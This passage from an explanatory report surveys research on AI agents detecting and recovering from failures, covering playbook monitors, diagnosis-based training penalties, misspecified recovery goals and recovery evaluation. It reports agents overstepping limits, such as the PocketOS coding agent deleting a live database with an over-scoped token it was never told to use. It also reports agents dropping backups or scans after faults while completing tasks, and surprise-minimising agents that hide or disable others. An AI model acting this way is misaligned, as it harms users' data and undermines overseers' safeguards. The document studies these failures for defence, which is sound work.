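*Sentry* argues that a lesson about failure can do harm when the agent reads it at the wrong time. The recovery rules that kept the WebShop agent from buying a matching item came from ACE, a method that keeps a growing playbook of advice and supplies it at the start of each task. The system called Sentry keeps its playbook out of the agent's sight until something goes wrong, and then works as follows:

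1. Before each action, it checks whether the environment can carry the action out. If it can't, the agent has to rewrite the action in a valid form.
2. If the action is valid, a language model reads the agent's last five rounds of reasoning, action and result. It looks for a lack of progress, such as repeated searches, and for reasoning that the observations don't support.
3. If it finds a failure, it names the type and retrieves at most five lessons from past recoveries of the same type, preferring those whose more detailed labels also match.
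4. The agent reads the diagnosis, the evidence and the lessons, chooses a new next step, and continues the original task from its current state. Nothing undoes its earlier actions.
5. After ten more rounds, a language model judges whether that particular failure has stopped and the agent is making progress again. It has no access to the task's reward or to any record of success.
6. If the answer is yes, the system saves a new lesson describing the trigger and the repair. Otherwise it saves nothing.

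One lesson from WebShop is to change an important search term if a search keeps returning the same irrelevant results. Another is to buy an item that meets the firm requirements instead of searching further.

The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B as both the agent and the monitor, and compared the system with four monitors that don't learn. The playbook was empty at the start of each run. In SWE-bench Lite, the agent must fix real software bugs. In Mind2Web Replay, it repeats recorded tasks on websites, and gets feedback and another try after a wrong action. The figures are averages over five runs.

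| Benchmark | Measure | No monitor | Best other monitor | *Sentry* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Reward, from 0 to 1 | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld | Checks passed | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Bugs fixed | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay | Steps completed in order | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

The WebShop result looks less impressive when full matches are counted separately. With the monitor, the agent bought something in 79 of 100 tasks, up from 23, but the purchase fully matched the request in only 14, up from 6. Purchases that didn't fully match rose from 17 to 65. The average reward gives credit for a partial match, whereas a user may prefer no purchase to the wrong one. Several lessons in the example playbook are instructions to commit to an item, and these probably explain part of the increase.

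To test the lessons themselves, the researchers built a playbook from 50 tasks and tried it on 50 others.

| What the agent receives | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and general advice, but no stored lessons | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| Stored lessons after a matching failure | 0.364 | 65.1% |
| The same, with the whole playbook always in the context | 0.296 | 59.9% |
| Stored lessons after a matching failure, with new ones added during the test | 0.495 | 72.9% |

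The stored lessons helped on new tasks, but keeping the whole playbook in the agent's context cancelled about half of the benefit. Removing the lessons about failures from ACE's playbook also improved its results, from 0.335 to 0.391 on WebShop and from 56.2% to 64.3% on Mind2Web Replay. Both comparisons changed how much text the agent read, so length may account for some of the difference. Length is less likely to explain a third result, in which the system always retrieved a few lessons but chose them in different ways. Randomly chosen lessons gave a WebShop reward of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for matched ones.

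Advice can also do harm when nothing has failed. When the monitor gave advice at regular intervals without first checking for a failure, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent earned with no monitor.

The researchers copied the agent's state at 200 points where the monitor had found a failure, then let one copy continue with help and the other without. The unaided copies served as a control, like the placebo in *ReplayRCA*. The failure stopped in 60.5% of the copies with help and 33.5% of those without, so about a third would have recovered anyway. The copy with help ended with a higher score in 74 pairs and a lower one in 25, and the other 101 pairs tied.

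The system depends on a language model's judgement of whether a failure has stopped. Two members of the research team reviewed 99 of these judgements and agreed with 81.8%. Saving lessons without any such judgement reduced the WebShop reward from 0.468 to 0.343. But even an accurate judgement covers only the failure that triggered the repair. An agent could stop repeating itself by buying the wrong lamp, and a lesson that bypasses a safety limit could enter the playbook if it stopped the original failure.

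Running the monitor took 1.54 times as many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, as running the agent alone. It added 7 seconds per task on WebShop and 46 seconds on Mind2Web Replay. It saved 46 seconds on AppWorld and 32 seconds on SWE-bench Lite, probably because the agent spent less time repeating unproductive steps.

The playbook has no rule for removing lessons. A lesson enters after one recovery that looks successful and stays even if later repairs based on it fail. The researchers suggest merging and pruning entries, mainly because the playbook may fill up with redundant or overly specific ones. An agent that works in a changing shop for months would also need to remove lessons that are no longer right.

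### Turning a diagnosis into penalties

Training can put lessons into the model's weights, but it has to determine which of an agent's many actions deserve credit or blame for the result, which is called the *credit assignment* problem. In GRPO, a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's final reward with the group's average. Suppose success earns 10, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 2.5, so every step of a successful attempt scores +7.5 and every step of a failed one scores −2.5, before any rescaling. A useless step in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the task. If all eight attempts fail, every step scores zero and the agent learns nothing from the result.

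*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's diagnosis of its own mistakes to fill this gap. The team first had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, diagnose 2,880 attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld. For each error, it had to name the step and quote the text exactly, and software rejected any quote that didn't appear at that step. The team sorted the remaining errors into a fixed list of types and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write the same kind of diagnosis. After training, the small model carried out the tasks and diagnosed its own attempts, knowing whether each had succeeded.

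Each type of error k has a price w_k between 0 and 1. To set the prices, the method compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. A type of error that is more closely associated with failure gets a higher price, and one that isn't associated with failure costs nothing. The total penalty for an attempt is

P = λ × (sum of the prices of its errors) / (number of steps)

where λ sets the overall strength. The method then divides P among the steps where the errors occurred, in proportion to their prices. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps, one error priced at 1 and two priced at 0.3. The prices add up to 1.6. With λ at 80, which is near its highest value in the ALFWorld run, P = 80 × 1.6 / 20 = 6.4. The first error costs 4.0 and the other two cost 1.2 each. (The full method also gives extra weight to the earliest error.)

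Each step's score is the attempt's final reward minus that step's penalty, and training compares this score with the average over all steps in the group. The method also compares steps taken in similar situations. When every attempt in a group fails, the agent can still learn from them because their penalties differ. The total penalty can't exceed 9, so in the main comparison a step in a successful attempt always scores higher than one in a failed attempt.

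The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. GiGPO is a version of GRPO that also compares steps taken in similar situations, and SEED trains the model on lessons it writes after each attempt.

| Training method | Household tasks completed | WebShop purchases fully correct | Search questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 55.1% | 39.7% |
| GRPO, after training on diagnoses | 71.6% | 66.4% | 45.7% |
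| GiGPO, after training on diagnoses | 80.6% | 68.0% | 46.5% |
| SEED | 84.3% | 74.2% | 44.4% |
| Penalties from diagnoses | 91.0% | 71.5% | 43.8% |

Much of the gain on household tasks came from learning to write diagnoses, which raised GRPO's result from 49.3% to 71.6% before any penalties were added. The penalties then helped raise it to 91.0%. On the search questions, which allow at most four steps, training with the penalties gave a worse result than GRPO and GiGPO did from the same starting point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties for individual steps help more on longer tasks, where the final reward is less informative about any one step. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

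The penalties often land on the wrong step. A separate language model read 300 failed attempts and picked the earliest step in each whose correction would most likely have led to success. The largest penalty fell on that step in 82 of the 300 attempts, compared with 21 of 300 for GiGPO. Checking quotes proves only that the agent wrote or read those words, not that they were a mistake. The penalty sizes are also based on correlations. At first, the agent received no penalty for forgetting which places it had already searched, although this later became the most heavily penalised error.

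### When the penalty falls on a check

One successful attempt shows how something useful can be penalised. The agent had to put a hot tomato on a side table. It took a tomato from the fridge and twice tried to heat it before going to the microwave. It then put the tomato inside, closed the door and tried again, but nothing happened. Later it assumed the tomato was hot, examined it and found it was cold. It then heated the tomato properly and finished the task in 19 steps.

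The total penalty was 5.52. About 89% of it fell on the three useless attempts at heating (2.11, 1.41 and 1.41), but 0.56 fell on the examination that revealed the mistake. The penalty applies to everything the model wrote at that step, both its reasoning and its action. The diagnosis may have correctly identified the belief that the tomato was hot as an error, but the penalty would still discourage the examination too.

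Whether such a penalty makes the agent less likely to look depends on how the other attempts went. The attempt succeeded, so the examination scored 10 − 0.56 = 9.44. If half the steps in the group belong to failed attempts, the average score is about 5, and training still makes the examination more likely. If all eight attempts succeed and the average penalty is 0.2 per step, the average score is 9.8. The examination is then 0.36 below average, so the main comparison makes it less likely.

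An agent that often succeeds could therefore learn to stop checking, since most checks find nothing wrong and a few incur a penalty. Mistakes it never looks for also leave less evidence in the record for diagnosing them later. In ALFWorld, the final reward limits this risk because delivering a cold tomato fails the task. In a shop where success only requires that an order exists, an agent could skip checking the order without losing any reward.

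The results don't show that this happened. Zhu and colleagues picked the tomato example by hand from early in training, and they didn't measure how often the agent examined things. Actions that had no effect fell from 3.0% to 1.7% of steps, whereas with GRPO they rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. Attempts also became shorter, averaging 12 steps near the end of training compared with about 22 for GRPO. Fewer checks would shorten attempts, but so would fewer useless actions and more successes. The penalties also shrink to zero by the end of training, which gives the agent some chance to recover a useful habit.

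Counting the agent's checks throughout training would help settle the question, especially in tasks where only a check can reveal a mistake the agent has made. A designer could also exempt actions that only read information, although an agent might then waste steps on looking. The same concern applies to the penalty for revisiting places. Looking again in a cupboard that was empty a minute ago is a waste in these household tasks, because it is still empty, but an agent in a shop finds out that its facts are out of date by looking again.

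### A recovery skill or a memorised fix

An agent that scores better after learning may have memorised that a confirmation call follows every order, or it may have learned how to find a missing step. Its scores don't show which until the task changes.

| Change in the shop | Agent with a memorised fix | Agent with a recovery skill |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmation call has a new name | Makes the old call, which fails | Finds the new call in the documentation |
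| The same error appears because the card has expired | Adds a confirmation call, which doesn't help | Tests both explanations and changes the card |
| The shop removes the confirmation step | Keeps making a call that no longer works | Drops the call once the evidence shows that it isn't needed |

Running the agent with its memory switched off would also show whether the lesson is stored in text or in the model's weights. A skill that depends on stored text can still be useful, but the agent can't use it if the text is lost or the harness retrieves the wrong entry.

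*Sentry* comes closest to the first of these tests, because its lessons helped on 50 tasks that hadn't contributed to the playbook. But those tasks came from the same simulated shop or collection of recorded websites as the ones that had, and the researchers didn't try lessons from one benchmark on another. Zhu and colleagues tested their agent on 134 unseen household tasks, but these belonged to the same six families as the training tasks and followed the same rules. Neither team changed the rules after its agent had learned a recovery, as Goel and colleagues did when they stopped ordinary trees from giving rubber, so the results don't show whether either agent would drop a fix that had stopped working.

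## What goes wrong when the goal of recovery is badly specified

An agent that learns new fixes and drops outdated ones can still do harm if it pursues the wrong result. The agent in the shop counted its order for two lamps as a success because its only test for success was whether an order existed. *Misspecified recovery* is recovery whose goal, limits or success test omits something its designers care about. Better learning doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a better learner is more likely to find a harmful shortcut that the specification allows.

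### Damage that the reward leaves out

Suppose a crate blocks a warehouse robot's usual path, and the robot learns a way round it by trial and error. It receives 1000 on arrival and −1 for each earlier step, much like RAPid-Learn's agent. One route takes 20 steps and crushes a parcel that the robot's model doesn't include. Another takes 30 steps and damages nothing. Before discounting, the routes score

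- short route: 1000 − 19 = 981
- long route: 1000 − 29 = 971

so the robot learns to crush the parcel. More practice won't change this, because the parcel has no effect on any reward the robot receives.

A penalty of more than 10 for crushing the parcel reverses the choice, but the size needed depends on how often the short route causes damage and on the penalty for each step. If the short route crushes the parcel only one time in five, the penalty for crushing has to exceed 50, because the robot incurs it in only a fifth of its attempts. If the damage is certain, a penalty of 20 is enough. But if a manager later raises the penalty for each step to 3 to speed up deliveries, the gap between the routes grows from 10 to 30 and the robot goes back to crushing the parcel.

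The penalty also works only if someone thought of the parcel. A designer can't list everything in a warehouse that a robot might break.

Listing what a recovery may change is often easier than listing the damage it must avoid. In the shop, the list of permitted changes might contain one new order and one new address. If that list is missing an entry, the agent stops and asks an unnecessary question, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden damage lets the agent do that damage. The unnecessary question usually does less harm, and the user finds out about it straight away. The agent still needs a way to detect changes, because a robot that can't sense the parcel can't tell that it has gone beyond its list.

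### A success test that ignores the conditions

Designers sometimes specify requirements for how an agent does a task but test only the end result. For example, an agent may have to back up a file before editing it. If the backup service fails and the agent edits the file anyway, the file comes out as the user wanted and the agent passes the test. The user has no backup and may not discover this until they need the old version.

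*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave seven language models 12 tasks that involved editing files, uploading documents or querying databases. Each required a protective step, such as making a backup, scanning a document for sensitive information, or checking access rights. The researchers compared runs without faults, runs with faults at random points, and runs in which the protective step itself failed. They checked the actual files, uploads and queries to see whether the protection was in place, and ignored what the agents reported.

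| Condition | Runs | Protection missing for any reason | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% (9 runs) |
| Protective step fails | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% (41 runs) |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost a protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task, so a test that checked only the end result would have passed them.

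Agents met faults at different rates in the two conditions, so the gap between 41 and 9 doesn't come only from how they respond to a failed protection. Agents also left out the protection in a third of the runs without a fault (first row). GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing protective step it left out the protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. Some of the models date from 2024, so the rates may be different for current agents.

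A second study, with four of the models and 1,296 runs, tested whether clearer information would help. The agents lost a protection after a fault in 314 runs and still completed the task in 284 of them. Whether the tool described its result as failed, incomplete or unknown made little consistent difference. In 68 runs, the agent carried on even after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was not in place. Every loss followed a new response from the model after the failure, so the agents dropped the protection while replanning rather than through calls they had already sent.

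Ma and colleagues address this by attaching each condition to the effect it protects, so that it still applies when the agent changes its plan. Software outside the model holds the conditions and checks them immediately before each sensitive action. It accepts any method that meets the condition, so an agent whose backup service has failed may copy the file with an ordinary command, but it must do so before editing the file. Copying the file after editing it would also leave a backup file, but the original contents would be lost.

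The software also ties its evidence to a specific version of a file, so a scan of a document no longer counts once the agent changes the document. Permissions need rechecking too, because a user can withdraw one between planning and action. In 112 scripted tests, a permission had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm after the plan was approved. A version of the software that rechecked permissions stopped all 112 actions, while a version without this check allowed them all.

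In a further experiment, agents without this software lost protections in 97 of 288 runs, while agents with it lost none in the other 576. Ma and colleagues point out that a working gate should produce zero losses, so the result confirms that they built it properly but doesn't show that it would cover every tool in a real company.

When a protective step failed, the models completed more tasks if the software also explained which condition was missing and how to meet it than if it only blocked the unsafe action. With the explanation, GPT-4o mini went from completing 9 of 35 tasks to 21 of 33, and DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less. The improvement for GPT-4o mini is uncertain because its margin of error reaches zero.

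This approach still relies on someone to write down the conditions, and any condition they leave out is unprotected. It also covers only the tools that pass through the gate. Conditions are probably easier to list than damage, because organisations already have rules about backups and access.

### When stopping is the harmful choice

A limit on an agent's actions can also leave something out. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent trying to rent a flat. It pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this goes beyond what the user allowed and ends the process. The monitor works as designed, but the user loses the deposit and receives an error message.

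A person in the same position could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman therefore argue that when stopping would cause an irreversible loss, the system should first tell the user what is finished, what is pending and what they could lose, and let them choose. They also propose attaching an undo action to each permission. A plan for undoing the work normally stays with the agent that made it, but a permission goes to the other company's agent, which may be the one that has to act.

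This is a position paper with no experiment. It acknowledges that the user may be asleep when the question arrives, which leaves a gap in its proposal. The example still shows why "stop if anything looks wrong" is an incomplete rule for an agent halfway through a task, because the rule ignores how the harm from escalating depends on when it happens.

### Rewarding an agent for not being surprised

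Since discrepancies are what start a recovery, a designer might reward the agent for having fewer of them. *Surprise* has a precise meaning in this research. It is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed. *SMiRL* (2019) turns this into a reward for each state s at time t:

r(s_t) = log p(s_t)

The probability p comes from a model that the agent fits to the states it has already met in the current run. A state with probability 0.5 gives a reward of −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 gives −4.6, so the agent gets the most reward in familiar states.

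There is a reasonable case for giving an agent the goal of avoiding surprise when its world keeps disrupting it. *SMiRL* argues that in such a world, an agent that seeks novelty can just watch things happen, while an agent that avoids surprise has to learn skills that keep its surroundings stable. But an agent can also avoid surprise by making weaker predictions or by not looking at its surroundings.

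The robot gripper's pressure reading was three standard deviations too high. If the robot weakens its prediction by raising its own estimate of the standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.12, the same reading is only one standard deviation too high and sets off no alarm, even though the gripper hasn't changed.

Whether the robot gains from vague predictions depends on how the designer scores it. If the score counts alarms, vaguer predictions are always better. Scoring by log probability discourages vagueness, because a wide prediction gives less probability to every normal reading. With bell-curve predictions and a true standard deviation of 0.04, claiming a standard deviation of 0.12 lowers the average reward by about 0.65 per reading. The robot can still choose not to look, even under this score.

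Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, rewarded an agent for unsurprising observations in a simulated world with two rooms. One room is empty. In the other, coloured particles move around unpredictably until the agent touches them with a "tag" action, which stops them for good. The agent sees only a small area around itself. It often hid in the empty room, where its observations were perfectly predictable, and left the particles moving, so the world stayed as unpredictable as before.

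Their remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the whole world, including the parts it can't see. They measure uncertainty with *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose the agent thinks a particle is equally likely to be in any of four squares, so its belief has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy stays at 2 bits while the agent hides. If the agent goes to look, it finds out where the particle is, but the particle keeps moving. The method therefore measures the entropy of the agent's beliefs averaged over the whole run. A particle that visits four squares equally often still contributes 2 bits even if the agent watches it constantly, and a particle that stays still contributes none. Agents rewarded for lowering this entropy sought out the particles and stopped them, while agents rewarded only for gaining information found the particles and watched them.

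The remedy depends on the agent's model, because an agent that doesn't know the particles exist has no uncertainty about them and no reason to look. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore wherever the model was inaccurate. One version of the reward, which lacked a term that encourages exploration, also led an agent to avoid looking in a different way. In a shooting game where monsters approach from all sides, the agent shot the monsters it could see, then turned slightly left and right so that it kept facing the area it had just cleared.

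A version that works well may be more worrying. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this reward would probably learn to trap or disable one another, because a disabled robot is easy to predict. Without safeguards, an agent might do the same to living things, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. The reward leaves out harm to others, just as the earlier reward left out the parcel.

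### The dark-room problem

Brain researchers had already argued about this. The *free-energy principle*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to minimise surprise. Critics asked why, then, people don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. According to a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since raised the objection again. He takes the dark room's lack of appeal as evidence that perception and action must have some purpose besides reducing surprise.

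The main reply is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H[S], from their entropy given a particular model, H[S | m]. An animal's model includes inherited or learned expectations, such as being fed and watered. A dark room without food soon violates these, so most animals would find it very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar point about preferences, and adds that a bat might be content in the dark.

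This is a good answer for animals, because evolution has supplied their expectations. The designer of an artificial agent has to supply them, which is another way of specifying the agent's goal. An expectation that the agent will deliver a parcel intact guides its behaviour as a reward for doing so would, and can omit the same things.

The agent's expectations also have to persist as it learns. *SMiRL* fits its model to the current run, so the longer the agent stays in the dark, the more probable the model makes darkness. Suppose the agent estimates this probability by counting, starting as if it had seen one dark moment and one light one. Its estimate is 2/3 after one step in the dark and 99/100 after 98 steps. As this agent gets used to the room, its reward for staying rises from −0.41 to −0.01.

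A designer can avoid some of these problems by preventing the learner from changing a few of its expectations. An expectation of moving forward would help Anderson and Perlis's driverless vehicle only if the vehicle couldn't revise it after an hour stuck at the fence. It also helps if someone other than the agent decides when to check the outcome. If the shop agent must read the list of orders after every purchase, and a separate program compares the list with the request, the agent can't improve its score by not reading the list.

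### Lessons that outlive the conditions they came from

When an agent stores the result of a misspecified recovery, it can repeat the harm in later tasks. Suppose the shop agent was tested on a new account with an empty basket. An order failed, and the agent recovered by emptying the basket and adding the item again. This was harmless because the basket contained nothing else, and the agent stored it as a rule. Months later, it applies the rule for a user who has been saving items in the basket for weeks, and deletes them. Emptying a user's basket was among the harms that recovering agents caused in the AppWorld study.

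A lesson that was sound when an agent learned it can become unsafe, without any change in its content, if the agent keeps it for longer, applies it more widely or gives it more authority than the original situation justified. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers on agents that change themselves through experience, treats this as a central problem. It cites evidence that experience from entirely harmless tasks has made web agents and robots less safe.

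A stored observation can gain authority in small steps. The agent notes that emptying the basket worked once, a later summary turns the note into advice, and the advice becomes a fixed step in the ordering procedure. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store something from permission to act on it. A shop might let an agent remember what happened in any earlier task, but let it change a user's basket only on that user's instructions.

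They also separate whether a possible lesson was useful from whether the agent has permission to use it more widely. An agent that keeps whatever worked checks only for usefulness, and with a bad success test it gets even that wrong. Because the shop agent's test counts a duplicate order as a success, each harmful use of its rule for rerunning failed blocks makes the rule look more reliable.

Deleting a harmful lesson from an agent's memory may not be enough if the agent has already copied it into summaries and procedures. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful run to show that a stored lesson can cause harm, while a defender who wants to show that a repair worked has to check every place the lesson could return from, including other lessons the agent derived from it, and check again after the agent has resumed learning. They found little research that does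 this. Most of the work they reviewed is about what an agent should store and retrieve, or how to block a harmful action as it happens.

This suggests storing each lesson with its source, the conditions at the time, and the later lessons that depend on it. The rule about the basket would then include the condition "the basket contained only items from this task", which the agent could check before applying the rule. However, the agent may not know which conditions mattered, because it had never seen a basket with anything else in it.

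### Whether cheap undo encourages carelessness

Being able to undo a mistake limits its damage, but it could also make mistakes more common. Bhatia and Neuman offer this as a hypothesis and note that nobody has measured the effect in agents. The effect would be a case of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. They compare it with the claim that people drive less carefully in cars with seatbelts, which researchers still dispute.

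A developer has to decide when an agent should ask the user before acting. Questions take effort to answer, and people who receive too many start approving them without reading. Suppose repairing a mistake by hand takes 50 times as much effort as answering a question. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1/50, or 2%. If automatic undo reduces the effort of repairing a mistake to twice that of answering a question, the threshold rises to 50%. An agent that is wrong 40% of the time would then go ahead without asking.

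This is reasonable if 2 is the whole cost. But suppose each cancelled order also costs the shop 10, because its staff have already packed the lamp. Then the full cost is 12, and the threshold should be about 8%. The developer, who benefits from an agent that asks fewer questions, doesn't pay the shop's costs and may not know about them. Some harms remain even after a perfect undo, since nobody can make a person forget an email they have read.

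Bhatia and Neuman propose that every automatic undo should leave a permanent mark on the record of the agent that caused it, even if no harm remains. Aviation similarly records near misses. The mark would lower the agent's reputation score, so other systems would trust it less in future. But if training or selection favours agents with clean records, it could favour agents that leave a mistake in place over agents that undo it. This risk would be smaller if developers used the record only to find faults and it didn't affect the agent's score.

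### The PocketOS deletion

A widely reported incident in April 2026 involved a guess, a missing protection and an undo that appeared to have failed. Most of the coverage relies on *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses.

According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database and made its backups unavailable.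 Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

Crane's customers could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Reports differ on how much data the company got back, mostly because they appeared at different times. *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, in The Indian Express, reported a partial backup with significant gaps, which matches Crane's first post. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both said the data had been restored, within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive getting involved.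 Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the protections. Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the volume they were supposed to protect, and quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit what a token was allowed to do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both have an interest in how people see the incident. But they agree that the agent found a token with too much access, used it to delete a live volume, and had no instruction to delete anything.

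When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the production database, it wrote what he calls a confession, saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had broken its rule against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

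The confession is a plausible reading of the record, but it doesn't establish the cause. The model wrote it after the event, in reply to a question that implied it had done wrong. Its actions fit several explanations. The agent may have falsely believed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, as the confession says. It may have given no weight to the rule, or the rule may have had little influence so late in a long task. Clearer documentation would help with a false belief but not with a neglected rule. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to replay the run with one thing changed, as in *ReplayRCA*, and none of the reports describes such a test.

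Several remedies would work whatever the cause. A token that could manage only web addresses would have made the deletion impossible. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface that the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Replit responded similarly after its coding agent deleted data from a customer's live database in July 2025. Its chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

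A 48-hour delay makes a deletion easy to undo, so the moral-hazard argument applies to it too. But a customer who doesn't notice the deletion within 48 hours loses the data, so there is still some reason to be careful.

### Specifying recovery from human preferences

A designer can ask people to compare recoveries and learn from their answers, instead of writing down everything that a good recovery should preserve. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, tried this for agents that have already caused harm. In one of their tests, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It could just delete the message, or it could also check who still has access, send the file to the right channel, and tell the people affected.

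Li and colleagues write the goal as an optimisation problem:

π* = arg max_π E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe

A recovery τ is the whole sequence of states and actions, starting from the harmful state. R(τ) scores how good people consider that recovery to be, and E is the average score over the recoveries that policy π produces. The condition on the right requires the final state s_T to be in the set of safe states. The best policy π* is the one with the highest average score among those that end safely. Scoring the whole sequence matters because two recoveries can end in the same state even if only one of them did damage on the way.

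The formula doesn't specify which states are harmful or what R is. Li and colleagues assume that something else can identify harmful states, so they don't address detection. They relied on people for R.

They first had a language model invent 775 situations in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices, 40 comparisons in all. From the explanations, the researchers drew up eight qualities to rate:

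- how much of the harm the plan addresses
- how well it keeps to the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
- whether it prevents the problem from happening again
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it informs the people involved
- how far it respects the user's choices

People then rated and compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when those plans were less thorough or did less to prevent problems in the long term. They gave more weight to communication and respect for the user's choices when the agent worked in mental health support, and more weight to speed when it routed urban traffic. The weight they gave to avoiding new harm didn't reliably change with the situation.

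Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If each person picked each plan half the time, they agreed on about 57.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues interpret this as real disagreement about values, but some of it may be noise, since people were judging written plans for invented situations.

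They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten recovery plans for each situation and carry out the best one. In one version, a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons picked the plan. In the other, GPT-4.1 picked it using a description of the eight qualities. They tested both on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop in which the agent has already done something harmful, such as exposing personal data, running malicious code or setting up part of the system wrongly. Each situation appears once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. People watched pairs of complete recoveries and chose the better one.

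| Agent | Rating compared with the plain agent | Chance that people prefer it to the plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan chosen by the trained model | +120 | 67% |
| Plan chosen using the written description | +75 | 61% |

The ratings work as in chess, so a lead of d points means a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of being preferred. Both improvements over the plain agent were statistically significant and were largest when the agent had only 15 steps. The plain agent didn't write ten plans and choose among them, so some of the improvement may come from planning more carefully. A test that picked one of the ten plans at random would have shown how much.

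These figures show which recovery people preferred, not how often the agent fully repaired the harm. People can prefer one recovery to another even if it leaves the system unsafe. The agents also didn't have to satisfy the condition in the formula, since the most attractive plan may not end in a safe state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't repair some kinds of harm. Like Bhatia and Neuman, they also warn that being able to recover could weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

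Preferences can capture concerns that a designer forgot to list, but only if the people judging a plan can see what it will do. The trained model learned from written plans, which describe what the agent intends. Someone comparing "take the short route" with "take the long route" would probably choose the short one unless the plan mentioned the parcel. The choice of judges matters too. The people who preferred quick, narrow fixes would not have to live with the results, and a rental company whose bookings had vanished might have put thoroughness first.

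## Testing whether an agent detects and recovers properly

Preferences can show which of two recoveries people like better. Someone deciding whether to accept an agent also needs to know how often it notices faults, how often it recovers from them, and how often it makes things worse. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a tester should measure them separately.

| What to measure | How to calculate it |
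|---|---|
| Missed faults | Share of runs with a fault in which the agent never notices it |
| False alarms | Share of runs without a fault in which the agent reports one or acts on one |
| Delay | Number of actions between the first observable sign of the fault and the agent's response |
| Correct diagnosis | Share of noticed faults for which the agent identifies the right cause |
| Task recovery | Share of runs with a solvable fault in which the agent meets every requirement of the task |
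| Added harm | Share of recoveries that make a change the task didn't allow, or ruin a run that would have succeeded |
| Timely handoff | Share of runs with an unsolvable fault that the agent hands over once it has enough evidence, and share of solvable runs that it hands over needlessly |

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures detection delay from when a change first becomes observable, which is fair because no agent can respond before then. A short average delay means little without the rate of missed faults, because missed faults don't count towards the average and a detector that catches only obvious faults can look fast.

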